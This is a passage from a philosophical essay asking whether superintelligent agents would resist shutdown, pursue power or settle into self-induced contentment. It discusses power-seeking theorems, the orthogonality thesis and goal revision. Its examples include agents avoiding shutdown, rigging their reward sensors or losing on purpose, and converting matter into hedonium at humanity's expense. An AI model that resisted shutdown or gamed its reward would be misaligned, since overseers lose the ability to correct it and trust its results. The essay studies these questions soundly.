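Thorstad also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They take an agent that receives a reward for each state it visits and consider every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. Under most shuffles, the agent does better by going where it can still reach more states. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself, so avoiding it is better under most shuffles.

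His most inventive objection returns to contentment. It replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless inner states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 96 states and the rest of the world has four, a patient agent with randomly assigned rewards will find its best state in Dreamland 96% of the time. The theorem that seemed to predict resistance to shutdown now predicts a retreat into Dreamland. If this is right, designers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would treat all those inner states as much the same, counting states is also weak evidence about whether agents would resist shutdown.

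The second answer is surely better. We could make Dreamland as attractive as we liked by describing the sheep in more detail, but a machine that wants paperclips would get none in any of Dreamland's states. So the example is a good objection to the theorem, but it gives no evidence that a superintelligent agent would choose contentment.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that such theorems ignore what designers do. Even if most shuffled rewards favour some behaviour, a trained system isn't necessarily likely to have one of those rewards. He also complains that the models give agents great cunning but a very crude psychology. These are fair criticisms of the proofs, but an unproved claim may still be true. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

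The claim Thorstad targets is also much stronger than what is needed to refute the Lebowski theorem, which predicts that the agent will stop gathering resources altogether. An agent that gathers a moderate amount and leaves people alone is as much a counterexample as one that takes over the planet. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or improve its own mind, because that would delay the delivery. Editing its memory to record a delivery wouldn't get you the milk either, so it goes to the store.

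## Whether intelligence can be separated from goals

Someone who expects every superintelligence to end up content can accept that Gallow's milk-fetching agent would go to the store if it had modest abilities, but deny that a brilliant one would. They might say that an agent that understood itself well enough would stop caring about milk. This claim about how intelligence shapes goals conflicts with at least some versions of the orthogonality thesis.

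### What the thesis says

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He claims only that more or less any combination of the two is possible in principle, not that every combination is equally likely or equally easy to build.

Armstrong admits in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally, which is why it includes the words "more or less". An agent that wants above all to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long. Nor can an agent function well if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or if it needs twenty years to check what the goal is. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and unmanageably complex goals. He defends the claim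 that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

He doesn't try to show that an agent's goal stays fixed as its intelligence grows. A superintelligence that wants paperclips might be possible even if every such machine lost interest in them within a week.

Whether intelligence can be separated from goals may also depend on the agent's environment. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish a strong thesis from a weak one in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*. The strong thesis is that in any given environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. The weak thesis is only that each combination is possible in some environment. If we read these as claims about goals that last, anyone who says that intelligence always leads to contentment denies the strong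 thesis. If they allow no exceptions for unusual environments, they also deny the weak one.

### Armstrong's defence

Armstrong starts from AIXI, the ideal agent on which Ring and Orseau based theirs, because it can pursue any reward signal. We can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, so there is an extremely capable theoretical agent for each such goal. AIXI is impractical, but we can imagine asking it to design an agent that could run in our world and would serve the same goal. Armstrong says that anyone who denies the thesis has to believe there is some goal that no efficient real-world agent could have. They would also have to believe that a human society that badly wanted to build an agent with that goal would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources.

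AIXI is a poor example for the dispute about contentment, however, because Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking version of it uses the delusion box. If we pair "make paperclips" with a reward signal and give AIXI that signal, the resulting agent pursues the signal rather than paperclips. Armstrong says in a footnote that he ignores the difficulties of measuring a goal, but the Lebowski theorem depends on those difficulties.

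His argument from oracles avoids this problem. An oracle, in his sense, is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. If a human-level agent with any goal can ask an oracle which of the agent's options best achieves that goal, the two together pursue it with superhuman skill, and neither needs a reward signal.

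The human-level agent could be a person. Suppose a mother asks an oracle how to save her sick son. One option is a drug that would convince her he had recovered, but the oracle truthfully tells her that he would die if she took it and did nothing else. She rejects it, and it's hard to see why a better oracle would change her mind. Someone who believes that any superintelligent agent would choose self-induced contentment could reply that the mother might think differently if she were superintelligent herself. They would then have to explain what she would learn that the oracle couldn't tell her.

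### Contentment as a point of convergence

Armstrong uses "convergence" for the claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. The idea that they would all settle into contentment is an extreme case. He objects that designers who suspected such a convergence would try to prevent it, since they want their machine to keep the goal they chose, and that a machine improving itself would try to prevent it too. For the claim to be true, nearly all of these attempts would have to fail. He also asks why failures would make goals more alike, when bugs and accidents seem at least as likely to make them more varied.

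The contentment argument doesn't need such a strong claim. If only agents that value their own reward become content, the argument is compatible with orthogonality, because "keep my counter high" is one more final goal an intelligent agent could have. Miller and colleagues take this view of wireheading. They accept the current-goals test, so if a machine turns up its own counter, they conclude we were wrong about its goal. On their view, its goal was always a high number, and it made paperclips only as a means to that.

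This answer is tidy, but it can explain almost any outcome. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) contains the same reasoning, in an exchange with the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did so had never been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal was to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later concedes that this is a bit circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. If every clever machine became content, we could use this reasoning to say afterwards that each had wanted contentment from the start, but we couldn't have used it to predict that outcome.

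A more useful approach, which Häggström credits to a suggestion from Armstrong, is to picture an agent's goal moving through a space of possible goals and ask where it can settle. It can settle almost anywhere if orthogonality holds, but in only one place if every superintelligence discovers and obeys the same morality. The number of places where it can settle could also be somewhere in between.

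Contentment has an advantage in this picture, because an agent with nothing left to want has no reason to move again. But an agent that protects its goal doesn't move either. Suppose that each time an agent revises its goal, it has a probability $c$ of landing on contentment and a probability $s$ of landing on some other goal that it then protects. Otherwise it lands on a goal that it will revise again. If it goes on until it settles, the probability that it ends up content is

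$$\frac{c}{c+s}$$

With $c=1\%$ and $s=4\%$, that is 20%. It reaches 100% only if $s=0$, meaning that contentment is the only goal an agent would keep. But the current-goals test suggests that $s$ is large and that many agents never make a first revision.

### Intelligence that examines its own goals

The usual argument that AI threatens human survival combines orthogonality with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that this argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim about losing control needs general intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. Orthogonality needs instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. A generally intelligent machine could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do, so we couldn't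 assume that every goal is possible for it.

A machine with only instrumental intelligence might not be dangerous. A chess program deals only with its board. To become a threat, it would have to reason about the world outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can realise this wouldn't also realise that some goals are better than others.

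Häggström replies that considering a thought is different from believing it. A superintelligence can consider anything we can, but its intelligence keeps it from believing falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. For a machine that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the claim that killing everyone has negative utility is false if the number of wins stays the same. If we gave the term another meaning, such as breaking more of the Ten Commandments, the machine could agree that killing everyone has negative utility and still not care.

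He also suggests that people change their goals so readily because they are confused about what they want. That seems hasty, since some changes of goal seem to result from thinking more clearly. Häggström considers it an open question how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals, and thinks the answer may depend on its design.

But suppose Müller and Cannon are right that the machine would revise its goals by reflection. It could consider the thought that being satisfied is better than winning at Go, but also the thoughts they list, such as that it is responsible for its actions, that it should keep its promises, and that dominating the world may cause suffering. A machine that took these seriously would have a reason to give up on dominating the world, but it would hardly settle for self-induced contentment while it had promises to keep and other serious reasons to act.

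### Working out what a goal means

Totschnig (2020) argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* that an artificial agent could rationally change its final goal. He says an agent's beliefs determine both what its goal means and whether it considers the goal valid, so the case for keeping goals is wrong to treat what an agent wants as separate from what it believes.

Even a precise technical goal can change in meaning. The definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and the second, which all depend on physical theories that might turn out to be wrong. Suppose designers had told a machine to collect phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning materials released. On learning that phlogiston doesn't exist, the machine could give up, or it could try to work out what its designers would have asked for if they had known.

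Totschnig's more ambitious point is about validity. He thinks a general intelligence would understand that a goal gets its force from some value it serves, and that without such a value the goal is "irrelevant and moot". It would therefore adopt only goals it found valid. He doesn't say which goals those would be, because philosophers haven't agreed on where values come from. But he expects the original goal to change in any case, whether values come from the objective world, the agent's reason, its evolution or its own will.

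The difficulty is explaining why understanding a goal would change what an agent does. You can learn that your taste for sugar is a leftover from evolution and still eat cake. A machine could likewise know that paperclips serve no higher value and keep making them, because nothing else motivates it. Totschnig uses "goal" to mean something that needs a justification, while defenders of orthogonality use it to mean whatever drives the agent's behaviour.

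If Totschnig is right, we can't predict what a superintelligence will want, so we can't predict that it will want contentment. His argument suggests one way that an agent might become inactive. It could look for a value that justifies its goal, find that no goal has one, and stop acting. But contentment would then seem pointless to it too, so it would have no reason to edit its counter or to guard it afterwards.

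Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, begins from the more practical problem that designers can't settle every question about a machine's goal in advance. An instruction to maximise paperclips doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that can never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper into clips. The machine therefore has to work out what its final goal is.

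What Petersen calls Hume's dilemma is a puzzle about how a machine could change its final goal. If it changes the goal for a reason, that reason depends on a deeper standard, which was its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary. Petersen's solution is for the machine to seek coherence, adjusting its beliefs and goals together until they fit, without treating any of them as immune to revision.

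Petersen argues that this process would lead a superintelligence towards ethics. A machine that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants, so it aims all of them at its goals. It can see that its designers aimed it at their goals in the same way, and that they got those goals partly from other people. To settle its own goal, it would have to make sense of everyone's. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He says goals simple enough to need no working out may be an exception, and keeping a reward signal at its maximum may be one of them.

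### Wanting what you already have

Petersen's later *Machines learning values* (2020) best explains why revisable goals might drift towards contentment in particular. Wishful thinking means adjusting your beliefs to match your desires. Petersen calls the reverse, adjusting your desires to match the facts, "thinkful wishing". People do this when they decide they never really wanted something they can't have. An agent that has to interpret its own goal may be tempted to do the same, because some interpretations are easier to satisfy than others.

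One of Petersen's examples shows how strong the temptation could be, though he uses it for another purpose. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. Petersen imagines that Harvard scores 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, while Columbia scores 5, 6 and 9. If Raiffa weights these at 50%, 30% and 20%, Harvard wins by 6.7 to 6.1. If he weights them at 30%, 30% and 40%, Columbia wins by 6.9 to 6.1. But if he can choose the weights that make him most satisfied, he can care only about culture and stay at Columbia with a score of 9.

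Whether an agent would do this depends on how it chooses between interpretations. Suppose it gives each interpretation $g$ the score

$$F(g)+\lambda S(g)$$

where $F$ is how well the interpretation fits the evidence about what the goal means, $S$ is how far the world already satisfies it, and $\lambda$ is how much weight the agent gives to being satisfied. A strict reading of "paperclip" might have $F=0.9$ and $S=0.1$, and a lax one $F=0.6$ and $S=1$. The agent chooses the lax reading if $\lambda$ is above 1/3. If $\lambda=0$, an easy reading has no advantage, however long the agent reflects.

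Coherence doesn't require $\lambda$ to be above zero, since wanting more paperclips is consistent with believing that there are too few. Petersen adds that an agent couldn't seek coherence purely for its own sake and would have to satisfy demands it already has. But learning from reward could have the same effect as a positive $\lambda$, because an interpretation of the goal that is easy to satisfy brings more reward. For example, Everitt and Hutter's chess agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to learn that losing was the goal. So thinkful wishing is a danger for some designs, but it doesn't follow from intelligence alone.

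### Goals that change in a bargain

An agent may also change its goal because of how others will react, like the paperclip machine that softened its goal to reassure its owners. In a stranger example from Miller and colleagues, a machine makes itself hate green paperclips so that its enemies will make them to hurt it, which increases the number of paperclips. A more intelligent machine would notice more such opportunities, so its goals would depend partly on its intelligence. This contradicts the strong orthogonality thesis but not the weak one, since a machine far more powerful than everyone around it doesn't need to bargain with them.

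A superintelligent agent might make itself content as part of a bargain with a stronger one. Häggström imagines that a stronger AI captures a paperclip machine and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor will maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if the machine obeys, and will otherwise destroy the machine and every paperclip it finds. The machine obeys because that leads to more paperclips. The captor could instead demand that the machine become content, and might prefer to, since a contented rival wouldn't compete with it. But this requires a captor that isn't content itself, so it can't explain why *every* superintelligence would become content.

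Competition among equals probably works against contentment, because a machine that had lost interest in the outside world would be an easy victim. Miller and colleagues expect that, under certain conditions, machines struggling to survive among many peers would converge on almost the same utility function, one suited to survival.

Their most worrying example involves two bargains in a row. A paperclip machine and a thumbtack machine form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful third machine whose goal is more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt that goal. They agree, because by their *current* goal the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The first machine now aims to reduce the number of paperclips, which it originally aimed to increase, though each change passed the current-goals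 test. A machine that would refuse to become content in one step might therefore become content in several. It could protect itself by refusing any change that is bad by its original goal, but its allies might then trust it less.

### Whether reason can motivate

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, because action also needs a desire. If he was right, a machine that wants to make paperclips and learns that easy, permanent contentment is available won't pursue it unless it also desires contentment. Hume's view supports the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom says the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if beliefs alone can sometimes motivate action, a strong enough desire for paperclips might outweigh them.

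Immanuel Kant held the rival view that greater rationality brings both a better understanding of morality and a stronger motive to act on it. Häggström says this would determine what every superintelligence does only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but he doesn't rule it out.

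Philosophers disagree about these claims. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that sincerely judging that you ought to do something gives you a motive or a reason to do it. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true share is probably lower.

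He also argues that internalism wouldn't help much even if it were true. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but say that the professor isn't making sincere moral judgements. In the same way, a superintelligence could write the best book ever on peace of mind and then go back to making paperclips, and an internalist could object only that the judgements in the book weren't sincere.

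According to Dung, refuting orthogonality would require showing that an agent needs particular goals to have or learn certain abilities. Contentment is unlikely to be one of those goals. An agent that became content early would have little reason to keep learning, which would probably hinder it from becoming superintelligent.

Dung finds some positive evidence for orthogonality in reinforcement learning, which developers can use to train a system to do well by almost any reward function, even a silly one. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever, collecting points without playing the game as intended. He takes this to suggest that a system's final goal is independent of its skill, though he leaves open whether every reward function could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence needs.

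This evidence is less helpful on the question of contentment. If training leads capable systems to value reward itself, as some proponents claim, they all share a final goal. Orthogonality would still be true of possible agents, but it would be a poor guide to the ones people train.

### Hedonism as the missing premise

Even if reason can motivate, and a superintelligence would pursue whatever it discovered to be good, we still need a premise about what is good to conclude that it would make itself content. The most obvious one is hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself.

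Hedonism is most persuasive to a mind that can feel pleasure. Such a mind wouldn't need an argument that pleasure is good, because it would seem to know this directly from experience. It might have no comparable evidence that paperclips are good. On reflection, it could conclude that pleasure, unlike its old goal, isn't arbitrary, which would give it a reason to choose contentment over another goal, such as staples or ecosystems.

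If pleasure is good, it is presumably good whoever feels it. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom considers what a superintelligence would do if this kind of hedonism were the true morality and the machine acted on it. It would have strong reasons to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are very inefficient by that measure, so it would kill us. Bostrom suggests that, if we could choose the machine's values, we might compromise by keeping the Milky Way for ourselves and letting it convert everything else. Even then, the machine would still be pursuing a goal in the outside world, not just its own contentment.

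The contentment argument therefore depends on *egoistic* hedonism, the view that only the agent's own pleasure is good for it to pursue. It also requires that pleasure have a limit, as Epicurus believed when he called freedom from pain and disturbance the highest pleasure. Otherwise, the agent could always use more matter to feel more pleasure. Even at the limit, it might want to protect its pleasure from interruption.

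A proponent could avoid these questions about value by claiming that every agent *in fact* wants only its own pleasure. This view, psychological hedonism, would supply something close to Premise 2 for agents that can feel pleasure. Joseph Butler, a bishop and philosopher of Hume's time, made a good objection to it. Much of our pleasure comes from getting things we already want, so we must want some things other than pleasure. If a machine enjoys making paperclips because it wants paperclips, its enjoyment can't be the only thing it wants.
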